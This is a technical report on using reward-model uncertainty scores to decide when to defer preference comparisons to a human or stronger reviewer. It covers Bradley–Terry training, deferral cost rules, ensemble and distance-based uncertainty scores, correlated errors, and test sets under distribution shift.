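# Measuring whether reward-model uncertainty supports selective deferral

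## What reward-model uncertainty is and what it means to defer on it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which outputs of another system people would prefer. Developers of large language models rely on reward models because human judgement is slow and costly. People compare thousands of pairs of answers, and the reward model learns from their choices and then scores far more answers than people could read. Some of its judgements are wrong. A system that could identify in advance which judgements are likely to be wrong could pass those cases to someone better placed to judge and act on the rest. Passing a case on is called deferral, and the human or stronger model that decides the deferred cases is called the reviewer.

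The reward model's own uncertainty is the obvious signal for choosing which cases to defer. But if the model has learned the wrong preferences, its estimate of its own reliability may also be poor.

### From comparisons to rewards

The training data consist of comparisons: one prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a person preferred. To turn such labels into a score for each response, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, gives it in the usual form. For a prompt x and responses y and y′,

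P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward, a single number for each response, and the sigmoid function σ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Training adjusts r to make the labels in the data as likely as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). This is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response two points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 if two points lower, so training pushes hardest on the comparisons the model gets badly wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every response to one prompt changes no predicted preference. This causes a problem for uncertainty estimates, discussed later.

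A trained reward model is mainly used in reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model that writes the responses) produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n responses to the same prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Overoptimization starts because both procedures favour high-scoring responses, including those the reward model scored highly by mistake.

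### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model can give a 50% preference between two responses for different reasons. Suppose a user asks for a birthday message, one response is funny, the other is warm, and people are evenly split between them. Another thousand labels would only confirm the split. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real disagreement or noise in human preferences. Now suppose the responses are mathematical proofs in a field that the training comparisons didn't cover. One proof is correct, and any competent mathematician would pick it, but the reward model still gives 50%. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more information would reduce it.

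*RewardUQ* gives a standard way to split the two. Let Y be the label (1 if people prefer the first response) and θ the parameters of the reward model, about which the training data leave some doubt. Then

Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ]).

The first term, epistemic uncertainty, measures how far the plausible reward models differ from one another. The second, aleatoric uncertainty, measures the noise that would remain even if we knew which model was right. Suppose there are two plausible reward models with equal weight. For the birthday messages, both give 50%, so the total variance of 0.25 is all aleatoric. For the proofs, one model gives 95% and the other 5%. The averaged probability is still 50%, so it can't distinguish the two cases. The total variance is also still 0.25, but 0.2025 of it now comes from disagreement between the models and 0.0475 from noise.

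In practice, the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less clear. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) models annotators whose reliability varies. Some tend to pick the response with the higher true reward, while others choose almost at random or even lean towards the worse one. A reward model that receives only pooled labels can't distinguish this variation from noise, but a model with information about the annotators could account for some of it. How much uncertainty counts as irreducible therefore depends partly on what information the model receives.

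The distinction is older than reward models. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that may decline to answer, separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines ambiguity rejection as declining inputs whose label is itself ambiguous, and novelty rejection as declining inputs from regions with little or no training data. The difference matters for deferral because a reviewer who knows the field can settle the question about the proofs, but no reviewer can settle the one about the birthday messages.

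### What to defer, and to whom

The most natural thing to defer is a whole comparison. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their reward model takes both responses as input and predicts the difference in reward directly. When its epistemic uncertainty passes a threshold, the system sends the comparison to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, which reasons in writing about the two responses before giving a verdict. That verdict replaces the reward model's own in training the policy. They do not defer on aleatoric uncertainty, because a judge may help little there, and they suggest that the same router could send its hardest cases to human annotators.

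A system can also defer on a single score by asking the reviewer to rate one response. This is harder because the Bradley–Terry model has no fixed zero point. If one reward model scores a pair of responses at 3 and 1 and another scores them at 13 and 11, they predict identical preferences but differ by ten points on each response. If disagreement between models is used to measure uncertainty, that difference looks like serious doubt. Xu and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about single scores is ill-defined when the data are comparisons. *RewardUQ* treats the problem as manageable and adds a training penalty that pulls scores towards zero so that the models share a common level. The penalty helps, but a comparison is still the cleaner unit, because whether the predicted preference is correct does not depend on the level of the scores.

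For agents, deferral applies to actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a model that manages a computer network and is unsure whether the operator would approve a route change it proposes. The right behaviour may be to explain the trade-off and ask for confirmation.

A system can ask a human a question without deferring. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. A deferring system asks because the current case needs a decision. These aims can lead to different questions, since the most informative case is not necessarily the one where a mistake would do the most harm.

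### The cost of asking

Reviews take time and money, so we need a rule for deciding when one is worthwhile. In classic work on character recognition, Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the best expected result. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the resulting rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining.

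Suppose acting on a wrong verdict carries a loss of 10, a review carries a loss of 1, and the reviewer is never wrong. If the reward model's verdict has a chance p of being wrong, acting on it carries an average loss of 10p. Deferring therefore has the lower average loss when 10p is greater than 1, which means when the chance of error is above 10%.

Real reviewers make mistakes too. If this one is wrong 5% of the time, deferral costs 1 for the review plus 10 × 0.05 for the errors that get through, or 1.5 altogether, and the threshold rises to 15%. In general, with q for the reviewer's chance of being wrong on the case, the rule is to defer when

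p > (cost of review ÷ cost of error) + q.

| Chance that the reward model is wrong | Cost of acting | Cost of deferring, perfect reviewer | Cost of deferring, reviewer wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 12% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The 12% case is worth sending to the perfect reviewer but not to the fallible one. If the Bradley–Terry probabilities are accurate, the 10% threshold means deferring to the perfect reviewer when the two responses' rewards are within about 2.2 points of each other, and the 15% threshold means deferring to the fallible one when they are within about 1.7 points.

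Research on learning to defer, which trains systems to choose between their own answer and an expert's, uses costs of the same form. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests, as a natural choice of cost, a weight times the expert's error plus a fixed fee. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best rule defers when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of the call. Chow's rule is the special case in which the second model is always right. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), when there are several reviewers and no fees, the best choice is the reviewer most likely to be right, as long as that reviewer is more likely to be right than the model. When reviewers charge different fees,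 *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) includes each reviewer's fee in the comparison.

Including both p and q in the rule also shows why the two kinds of uncertainty should be treated differently. Disagreement among people raises both the reward model's chance of error, p, and the reviewer's, q, so the gap between them stays the same. On the birthday messages, both are 50%, so paying for a review does not reduce the chance of error. Uncertainty about things the reward model hasn't learned raises only p.

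A reward model should never estimate more than a 50% chance that its verdict between two responses is wrong, since it would otherwise have picked the other response. At these prices, that estimate therefore never justifies calling a reviewer who is wrong on 40% or more of the hard comparisons.

q also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases that they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their error rate on healthy cases therefore rose from 17% to 28%, and with the costs above, the deferral threshold for such cases would have to rise from 27% to 38% within a few hours. Mou and colleagues also found drift in crowdsourced image annotation, which looks more like preference labelling than radiology does. Nine annotators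 who had passed the attention checks of a well-known dataset lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions.

### Three conditions for useful deferral

The cost rule takes p and q as known, and in practice nobody knows either. What a working system has is an uncertainty score (a number by which it ranks cases for deferral, higher meaning less sure), a threshold on that score, and a reviewer. Something has to hold for each:

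1. The uncertainty score ranks errors above correct verdicts.
2. The threshold keeps its meaning when the cases change.
3. The reviewer does better than the reward model on the deferred cases.

An uncertainty score doesn't have to be a probability to rank cases for deferral. It only needs to put them in the same order as their expected loss, a property Franc and colleagues call proper. Suppose the reward model gets 20 of 100 comparisons wrong and the budget covers 20 reviews. With a perfect ranking, all 20 errors go to the reviewer. With a random ranking, four do on average. Coverage, the share of cases the reward model decides itself, is 80% either way. Selective risk, the error rate among those cases, is zero with the perfect ranking and averages 20% with the random one.

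Ranking cases by uncertainty does not, however, determine the threshold for deferring. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out that Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a probability falls on. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, the rule accepts a prediction whether its probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both exceed 0.8. Mistakes in estimating probabilities close to the threshold can change the decision, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions once the estimated probabilities contain errors.

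Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on, is a likely source of such errors. The reward model of Xu and colleagues was right on 79% of held-out comparisons from its training source but on only 45% of the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, a benchmark whose responses emphasize differences in style. Suppose a cut-off marked a 10% chance of error on the old cases and marks a 30% chance on the new ones. The expected loss from acting on a case just below the cut-off rises from 1 to 3, while the loss from a review stays at 1. This can happen even if the uncertainty scores rank the cases as well as before.

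*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of deferring a case as the human's correctness minus the model's. The effect is +1 when the reviewer corrects a model error, −1 when the reviewer gets wrong a case the model had right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an error costs 10, a review costs 1, and the system defers 100 comparisons, of which the reward model would have got 60 right. A reviewer who gets 85 right reduces the number of errors by 25, which saves 250 for a review cost of 100. A reviewer who gets 68 right saves only 80 for the same cost, so the system would have done better not to defer.

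Even when a model's uncertainty ranks its own errors well, deferring on it can work poorly if the reviewer is weak on the cases it receives. Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a general image classifier with a larger network trained on every dog picture in the collection but only a few per cent of the other pictures. Deferring when the first model had low confidence did clearly worse than a rule that also used the second model's confidence, because low confidence alone can send the second model pictures of things other than dogs. They show that the first model's confidence is enough when it ranks cases in the same order as the gap between the two models' error rates, for example when the second model's error rate is the same on all cases.

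Average accuracy can also make a judge look less useful than it is. On the chat part of RewardBench, another benchmark of comparisons, the judge that Xu and colleagues used scored 95.5%, slightly below their reward model's 95.8%. When they sent the judge the most uncertain 42.5% of comparisons across the benchmark, accuracy on chat rose to 98.3%, because the judge was more accurate than the reward model where the reward model was unsure.

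This matters most for an agent that should ask before acting on a reward it may have learned wrongly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising expected reward is not enough when the variance of the reward is large, and that in safety-critical settings uncertain preferences should lead to caution or human review. But this safeguard works only when the uncertainty score is high. If the learned reward is wrong and the score is low, the agent makes a confident error and acts without asking.

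These errors are also hard to notice in ordinary use. As Mou and colleagues note, a deferring system consults the expert only on the cases it defers, so the review log contains no second opinion on the others. Finding the cases that the system should have deferred but didn't therefore requires checking verdicts outside that log. An operator who relies on the log alone may see the expert often correcting the system and reasonably conclude that it defers when it should, even if it is missing other cases.

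## Choosing the uncertainty score to test

A reward model's uncertainty score can measure how narrowly the model preferred one response to another, how much several models disagree, or how unfamiliar the case is. These scores differ widely in how much compute they need, and an error that isn't deferred under one score may rank among the most uncertain cases under another.

### The margin

The simplest uncertainty score is −|m|, where m = r(x, y) − r(x, y′) is the reward margin between the two responses. It needs only the reward model's outputs, and ranking by it sends the comparisons with the smallest margins to the reviewer first. Converting the margin into a chance of error, 1 − σ(|m|), gives the same order.

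A small margin can come from either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) studied summaries of online posts and news articles, and judged that aleatoric uncertainty varied a lot between comparisons and was often large enough to mask epistemic uncertainty. On data like that, deferring by margin would send reviewers many comparisons that none of them can settle.

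A more serious problem is that nothing in training shrinks the margin on unfamiliar inputs. If longer answers earned higher rewards in the training data, an extremely long answer may win by a large margin. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) argues that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model provides no uncertainty about the reward. It also points out that a 51% preference and a 99% preference enter the training data as the same label, which makes the resulting probabilities less accurate.

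### Spread across several models

An ensemble is a set of K reward models trained on the same task with different random choices. *RewardUQ* uses their average as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty:

u(x, y) = √[ Σₖ (rₖ(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² / (K − 1) ].

Disagreement among ensemble members is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. Random differences in training should make the members predict different rewards only where the data don't determine the reward.

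The most resource-intensive version trains K complete models. Gleave and Irving made each member by copying the same pretrained language model and giving the copy a new random final layer. They then trained the member's whole network on a random half of the comparisons at double weight, a form of bootstrapping. Using such an ensemble during policy training means keeping every member in memory. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) describes this as impractical for large models.

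A version that needs less compute runs one language model to get an embedding (the list of numbers that represents the prompt and response) and puts K small networks, called heads, on top. *RewardUQ* used 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units, and penalised each head for moving away from its random starting point, to keep the heads diverse. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) pairs each head with a second network with fixed random weights, and the head learns a correction to that network's output. Training should make the corrected outputs similar where there are data, but elsewhere they can still differ because the random networks differ.

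LoRA adapters fall between the two. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the language model's own weights and trains small added matrices, so each member can change the embedding as well as the final score. An ensemble of eight adapters takes far less memory than eight models, but each adapter still needs its own run through the network. *RewardUQ* used adapters of rank 16, where the rank sets the size of the matrices. *POETS* (2026), which studied ensembles of policies rather than reward models, found that raising the rank from 16 to 256 made members more diverse, and that bootstrapping did too.

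Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single model. Dropout switches off random units during training. If it stays on when the model is used, K runs with different units switched off give K rewards, and their standard deviation is computed as before. *RewardUQ* applied this to a policy trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's implicit reward is λ log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the policy before training and λ is a constant. The random masks that switch off units act just before the final layer, so the earlier layers, which take most of the compute, run only once for all 20 masks. The size of the spread depends on the share of units the designer chooses to switch off, but ranking cases by their spread may still be useful.

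Small ensembles also give noisy estimates of variance. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of a variance estimated from K members as √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members and 32% for 20. With five members and normally distributed rewards, the estimates for two unrelated comparisons with the same true variance would differ by a factor of two or more about half the time, so some of the ranking would be noise.

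### Distance from the training data

A Bayesian linear head calculates the disagreement instead of sampling it. The reward is θᵀz, where z is the embedding and θ a list of weights. After training, a Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the best weights, wide in the directions that the data leave open and narrow in the others. The uncertainty score is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = λI + Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ dᵢᵀ.

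Here dᵢ is the difference between the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in training comparison i, wᵢ is a weight that is largest when the two responses have similar predicted rewards, and λ now sets the strength of the prior on θ. *RewardUQ* leaves out the wᵢ to save computation.

Suppose embeddings have two features, λ is 1, and each of 99 training comparisons has responses that differ only in the first feature, by one unit. Without the weights, H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new difference of one unit in the first feature gets u = 0.1, while the same difference in the second gets u = 1, because the training responses never differed in the second feature.

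Zhang and colleagues use a formula of the same form but build the matrix from the embeddings of single responses rather than from differences, which changes what counts as familiar. Suppose every response in the example had the value 1 in the second feature, and in each pair the first feature was 1 for one response and 0 for the other. With their matrix, the second feature would count as well covered, and a difference of one unit in it would score 0.1 (before a constant scaling factor) instead of 1, even though the labels carry no information about whether people like that feature.

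Both methods rely on the embedding. Zhang and colleagues justify this by arguing that pretrained embeddings generalise broadly, while the final weights depend entirely on the preference data. But suppose one of two proofs is wrong because of a flaw that barely changes its embedding. The difference between the two embeddings is then close to zero, and so are the margin and any uncertainty calculated from that difference. Deferral based on the plain margin would send this case to the reviewer, but deferral based on the more sophisticated score would not.

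Xu and colleagues used a spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP) in their router. Their pairwise model reads the prompt and both responses as one text and produces an embedding h for the pair. A fixed random transformation turns h into D features,

φ(h) = √(2s²/D) · cos(Wh + b),

where W and b are random numbers that training never changes and s² sets the scale. A linear layer on φ gives the predicted reward difference g. The uncertainty score is

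u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ), with Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the predicted preference on training pair i, and λ and τ are constants. This resembles the linear head, but the cosine features make similarity between two pairs fall off with distance. Spectral normalization limits how strongly a layer can stretch its input, which helps distances between embeddings reflect real differences between the texts.

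The final prediction is g/u. If g is 2, the predicted preference is 88% when u is 1 and 73% when u is 2, so distance from the training data lowers the stated confidence without changing which response is preferred. But distance is only a proxy for error. If the annotators often mistakenly preferred long, wrong answers, another such answer is close to the training data and gets a low uncertainty score.

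### Predicted noise

Some reward models output both a reward and a variance for each response. *RewardUQ* describes the usual version, which treats the reward as a draw from a normal distribution, so that more variance pulls the predicted preference towards 50%. With a margin of 2, a standard deviation of 2 on each response lowers the preference from 88% to roughly 73%. The variance captures aleatoric uncertainty. But a margin of 1 with no noise also gives 73%, and telling the two explanations apart requires comparisons with other responses, not just more labels on that pair.

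Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, predict quantiles of the reward instead. Their training data need a numeric rating for each response. If e is the rating minus the predicted quantile at level τ, the loss is

τ · max(0, e) + (1 − τ) · max(0, −e).

At τ = 0.9, a prediction one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss and a prediction one point too high adds 0.1, so the average loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction. Conformal prediction then uses held-out ratings to choose how many neighbouring quantiles an interval must span to cover the desired share of ratings. The uncertainty score is half the interval's width.

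The loss trains the reward model to predict how widely ratings vary on the training responses, but nothing in it forces the interval to widen on other responses. Pan and colleagues are therefore too generous in reading a wide interval as a sign that the model is uncertain because a response is unusual. Their guarantee for individual inputs also assumes that the learned quantiles approach the true ones, which is the assumption most likely to fail after a distribution shift.

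### Votes from a judge that writes out its reasoning

Some reward models are language models that write a judgement comparing two responses and then pick the better one. Sampling the judgement N times gives N votes, and the share of votes against the majority can serve as the uncertainty score. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) took the majority of 16 votes from such a judge, eight with the responses in each order. A split of 12 to 4 would give a score of 0.25.

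Using both orders matters because, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes, these judges are sensitive to the order of the options. A judge that always picked whichever response came first would vote 8–0 in one order and appear certain, but its count across both orders would be 8–8.

Sixteen votes allow only nine different splits, so many comparisons tie and need a second score to rank them. Each comparison also requires 16 written judgements. An alternative in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) needs much less compute. It takes the probabilities of "True" and "False" at the point where the judge gives its verdict and calculates their entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, probabilities read from judges this way are badly overconfident. They may still rank cases well. If the judge has already written out its reasoning, though, that text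 has probably determined the verdict, so the entropy mostly reflects that one line of reasoning.

Repeated votes mix both kinds of uncertainty. Because they all come from one model, an error it learned in training can appear in all 16 votes.

A reward model that scores single responses needs two runs for every comparison, one for each response, before anyone asks about uncertainty. The costs then compare like this:

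| Score | Runs of the large model per comparison | Extra work in training | Main kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | None | Both, mixed |
| K separate models | 2K | K full models | Epistemic |
| K small heads | 2 | K small networks | Epistemic, in the heads only |
| K LoRA adapters | 2K | K adapters | Epistemic |
| Monte Carlo dropout before the last layer of a DPO policy | 2, plus 2 of the original policy | Dropout during training | Epistemic, roughly |
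| Bayesian linear head | 2 | Building H from the training pairs | Epistemic, in the last layer only |
| SNGP on a pairwise model | 1, covering both responses | One extra pass over the data for Σ | Epistemic |
| Predicted variance or quantiles | 2 | A different loss, and ratings for quantiles | Mostly aleatoric |
| N written judgements | N generated texts | None | Both, mixed |

### The offset problem

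Bradley–Terry training does not fix the absolute level of the rewards, so the rewards of two ensemble members may differ by an offset that depends on the prompt, which Eisenstein and colleagues write as C(x).

Suppose one ensemble member scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 6. Both members give the first response a margin of 1 and a 73% chance of being preferred. The standard deviation of the margin is therefore zero, even though the standard deviation of each response's score is about 3.5.

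Suppose that on another prompt the first member gives the two responses scores of 2 and 1, and the second gives them 1 and 2. The members pick opposite winners, yet the standard deviation of each response's scores is only about 0.7. Ranking by the spread of single scores would defer the first comparison ahead of this one, even though the members agree completely on the first.

Confidence intervals built on those spreads have the same problem. *RewardUQ* bounds a preference by combining the highest plausible reward for one response with the lowest for the other. For its ensemble of heads, it sets these limits two standard deviations from the mean. In the 2, 1 and 7, 6 example, the bounds on the preference would be almost 0% and almost 100%.

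A Bayesian linear head can have the problem even with only one model. If the second feature in the two-feature example records the prompt's topic, it has the same value for both responses. With embeddings (1, 1) and (0, 1), each response on its own has an uncertainty of about 1, almost all of it from the topic. Their difference, (1, 0), has an uncertainty of 0.1 because the topic cancels out.

One remedy is to centre the rewards. *RewardUQ* does this with a penalty from Eisenstein and colleagues, which is proportional to the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), the summed rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. The members above have sums of 3 and 13, and the penalty pushes each towards scores of 0.5 and −0.5. It acts only on training prompts, so members could drift to different levels again on unfamiliar ones, where the uncertainty score matters most. Subtracting each member's average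 over the responses to the same prompt works on any prompt. The average has to be taken per prompt rather than over the whole dataset because the offset changes from prompt to prompt.

Measuring the spread of differences, as the standard deviation of the members' margins, is simpler. The offset cancels, and no retraining is necessary. This requires storing every member's score for every response, because the spread of the margin can't be recovered from separate averages and standard deviations. For the Bayesian linear head, the same fix is to replace z with z − z′.

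Gleave and Irving use the variance of the members' preference probabilities rather than the spread of their margins. This can reverse which of two comparisons counts as more uncertain. If two members give margins of 4 and 8, the margins have a standard deviation of 2.8, but the probabilities are 98.2% and 99.97%, so both members clearly favor the same response. Margins of −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of only 1.4, but the probabilities are 27% and 73%, so the members favor different responses. The spread of probabilities is better for deciding which comparisons to defer, because it gives little weight to disagreement about how much better a clear winner is. The spread of margins is more relevant when the size of the reward is used to train a policy.

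A pairwise model like that of Xu and colleagues avoids the problem because it never scores a response on its own. Reward models trained on numeric ratings also avoid it, because the ratings fix the level of the scores.

### Mistakes that the members share

Taking differences removes one source of falsely high uncertainty, but an ensemble's uncertainty can also be low when its ranking is wrong. Suppose the second response is better, with a true margin of −1. Three members share an error of +3 and have individual errors of −0.2, 0 and +0.2. Their margins are 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, so all three score the worse response higher, with a spread of only 0.2. Adding members that share the error would make the average more stable but wouldn't remove the error.

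Ensemble members fine-tuned from one pretrained model can share errors because they start with the same representation of language, and fine-tuning changes it only to a limited extent. Gleave and Irving suspect this is why their ensemble's spread correlated only weakly with its errors. They see a trade-off, because a reward model must stay close to its pretrained starting point to learn from few comparisons, but staying close makes the members alike.

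To test the effect of the starting point, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models performed similarly on familiar data. For example, the set trained to judge summaries of Reddit posts had a mean accuracy of 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when one reward model chose the best of several responses, others from the same pretraining run rated its choices more generously than those from different runs did. Two reward models from different pretraining runs also chose different winners from 16 responses more than half the time, on both the summary and the dialogue task. Comparing only reward models that share a pretraining run therefore misses disagreement that would be useful to a deferral system.

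Pretraining the ensemble members separately only partly solves the problem, because they still all rewarded some of the same superficial features, such as answers in list form. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suspect that Monte Carlo dropout has the same weakness.

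*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) finds that ensemble diversity falls as a power law in the share of training that members have in common before branching. The paper describes this as a limitation of LoRA ensembles and of methods that approximate uncertainty around a single trained model, which would include the Bayesian linear head. Errors caused by the whole model family's limited capacity never appear as disagreement between members. The paper also finds that disagreement shrinks as models grow, but more slowly than this capacity error, so ensembles of larger models should capture a growing share of the epistemic uncertainty.

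Using models from different companies makes their errors only partly independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, and concluded that the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for n judges with average correlation ρ, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the same figure. It also implies that adding more judges with the same correlation could never provide more information than 4.8 independent ones. Errors were more closely related among the most accurate judges, even across providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more closely related errors among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

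A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper type of judge, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the main decision model tested. Some of these may not be model errors in the usual sense, since unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters could also have contributed.

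### Which scores to enter

Every test should include the plain margin. It needs no extra computation, and a score that takes more compute isn't worth running if it can't beat the margin. If the reward model is an ensemble, the margin should come from the ensemble's average, so that both scores rank the same verdicts. Otherwise, better accuracy can be mistaken for better ranking. An ensemble that is right 75% of the time will look better than a single model that is right 72% of the time, even if the ensemble's spread ranks errors no better than chance.

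A reasonable first choice to test alongside the margin is the spread of preference probabilities across a set of small heads, because it needs no further runs of the large model. The same head outputs give a second score, which averages the probabilities and ranks cases by how close the average is to 50%. This score combines the uncertainty within each head with the disagreement between them. The test should also include a distance score, either the Bayesian linear head applied to z − z′ or SNGP if a pairwise model is available, because it can flag an unfamiliar case even when every head gives the same wrong answer.

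If the budget allows one expensive score, an ensemble whose members had different pretraining is a better choice than a larger ensemble built from the same pretrained model. LoRA adapters are a compromise. Predicted variance is useful mainly for checking whether the other scores lead to deferring comparisons with no clear winner, and quantiles make sense only where there are numeric ratings. For a judge that writes out its reasoning, the entropy of the verdict word is the equivalent of the margin, and the score to test against it is the vote split across both orders of the responses.

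In *RewardUQ*, no method performed best across all models and datasets, so published comparisons alone can't settle which one to test. Evaluators should use separate data to fix the number of ensemble members, the regularisation and the rule for combining scores before the test, because if they try enough variants, one will beat the margin by luck.

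## Building a test set that contains the relevant shifts

An uncertainty score may identify errors well on comparisons like the training data but miss them once a policy has learned to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A test therefore needs several sets of comparisons, ranging from ones like the training data to ones with responses optimised against the reward model, with separate results for each set.

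### From familiar data to optimised responses

The easiest test set to build consists of held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data, with the same kinds of prompts, response writers and annotators. Xu and colleagues used the validation split of HelpSteer2-Preference, the dataset they used to train their reward model. An uncertainty score that ranks errors badly on this set is probably not worth testing further. A good result is only weak evidence about other data, because almost everything in the set resembles the training data.

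The next two sets each change one thing. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls these changes prompt shift, where the test prompts come from a different distribution, and response shift, where the prompts are familiar but the responses come from a different source. For example, a reward model trained on cooking questions faces prompt shift when users ask about tax, and response shift when a new model answers the cooking questions.

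Most ready-made test sets change prompts and responses at once. Xu and colleagues used RewardBench and RM-Bench as their shifted data, so their results can't separate the effect of new prompts from the effect of new responses. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) avoids this by reporting accuracy and calibration error separately for each combination of familiar or shifted prompts with familiar or shifted responses. If undeferred errors rise only where the responses are new, adding more varied prompts to the training data is unlikely to help.

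The fourth set comes from the current policy, which answers each prompt at least twice. *RLAnything* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. The policy attempts each task 16 times. The outcome label is whether the attempt succeeded, and the label for each step is the majority vote of repeated evaluations by a stronger model. This kind of set most closely matches the responses the reward model will score next, but it has to be collected again after more training because the policy changes.

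The hardest set contains responses that the reward model has helped to select or produce. Best-of-n selection is the easier way to build it. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), a language model wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, the trained reward model chose one, and two other reward models scored the choice. A larger n makes the set harder because it is more likely that a response the reward model badly overrates is sampled and chosen. PPE Correctness, a benchmark described in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), has 2,555 prompts from tasks with checkable answers, each with 32 responses labelled for correctness, so it allows selection from up to 32 responses with no new labelling.

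For a deferral test, the evaluator can pair each selected response with a random one from the same group and determine which is actually better. The selected response has the higher reward by construction, often by a large margin, so a rule that defers only when the reward margin is small will tend not to defer these pairs.

An uncertainty score that passes this test may still fail in reinforcement learning. Training can make responses common even if the original policy was very unlikely to write them, whereas selection only returns responses that policy was already fairly likely to write. Testing a score for use in reinforcement learning therefore requires responses from several checkpoints of a policy trained against the reward model. A later section describes such an experiment.

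### What the public benchmarks contain

Three public benchmarks cover parts of this series, mainly new prompts and new kinds of response.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of the responses | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | About 3,000 comparisons | Often a stronger model against a weaker one, or correct code against buggy code | Known source or known error, with manual checks |
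| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | Mostly GPT-4o on both sides | Unit tests, known answers and human checks |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, usually one right response and three wrong ones | 20 models, some of them instructed to make mistakes | Different for each domain |

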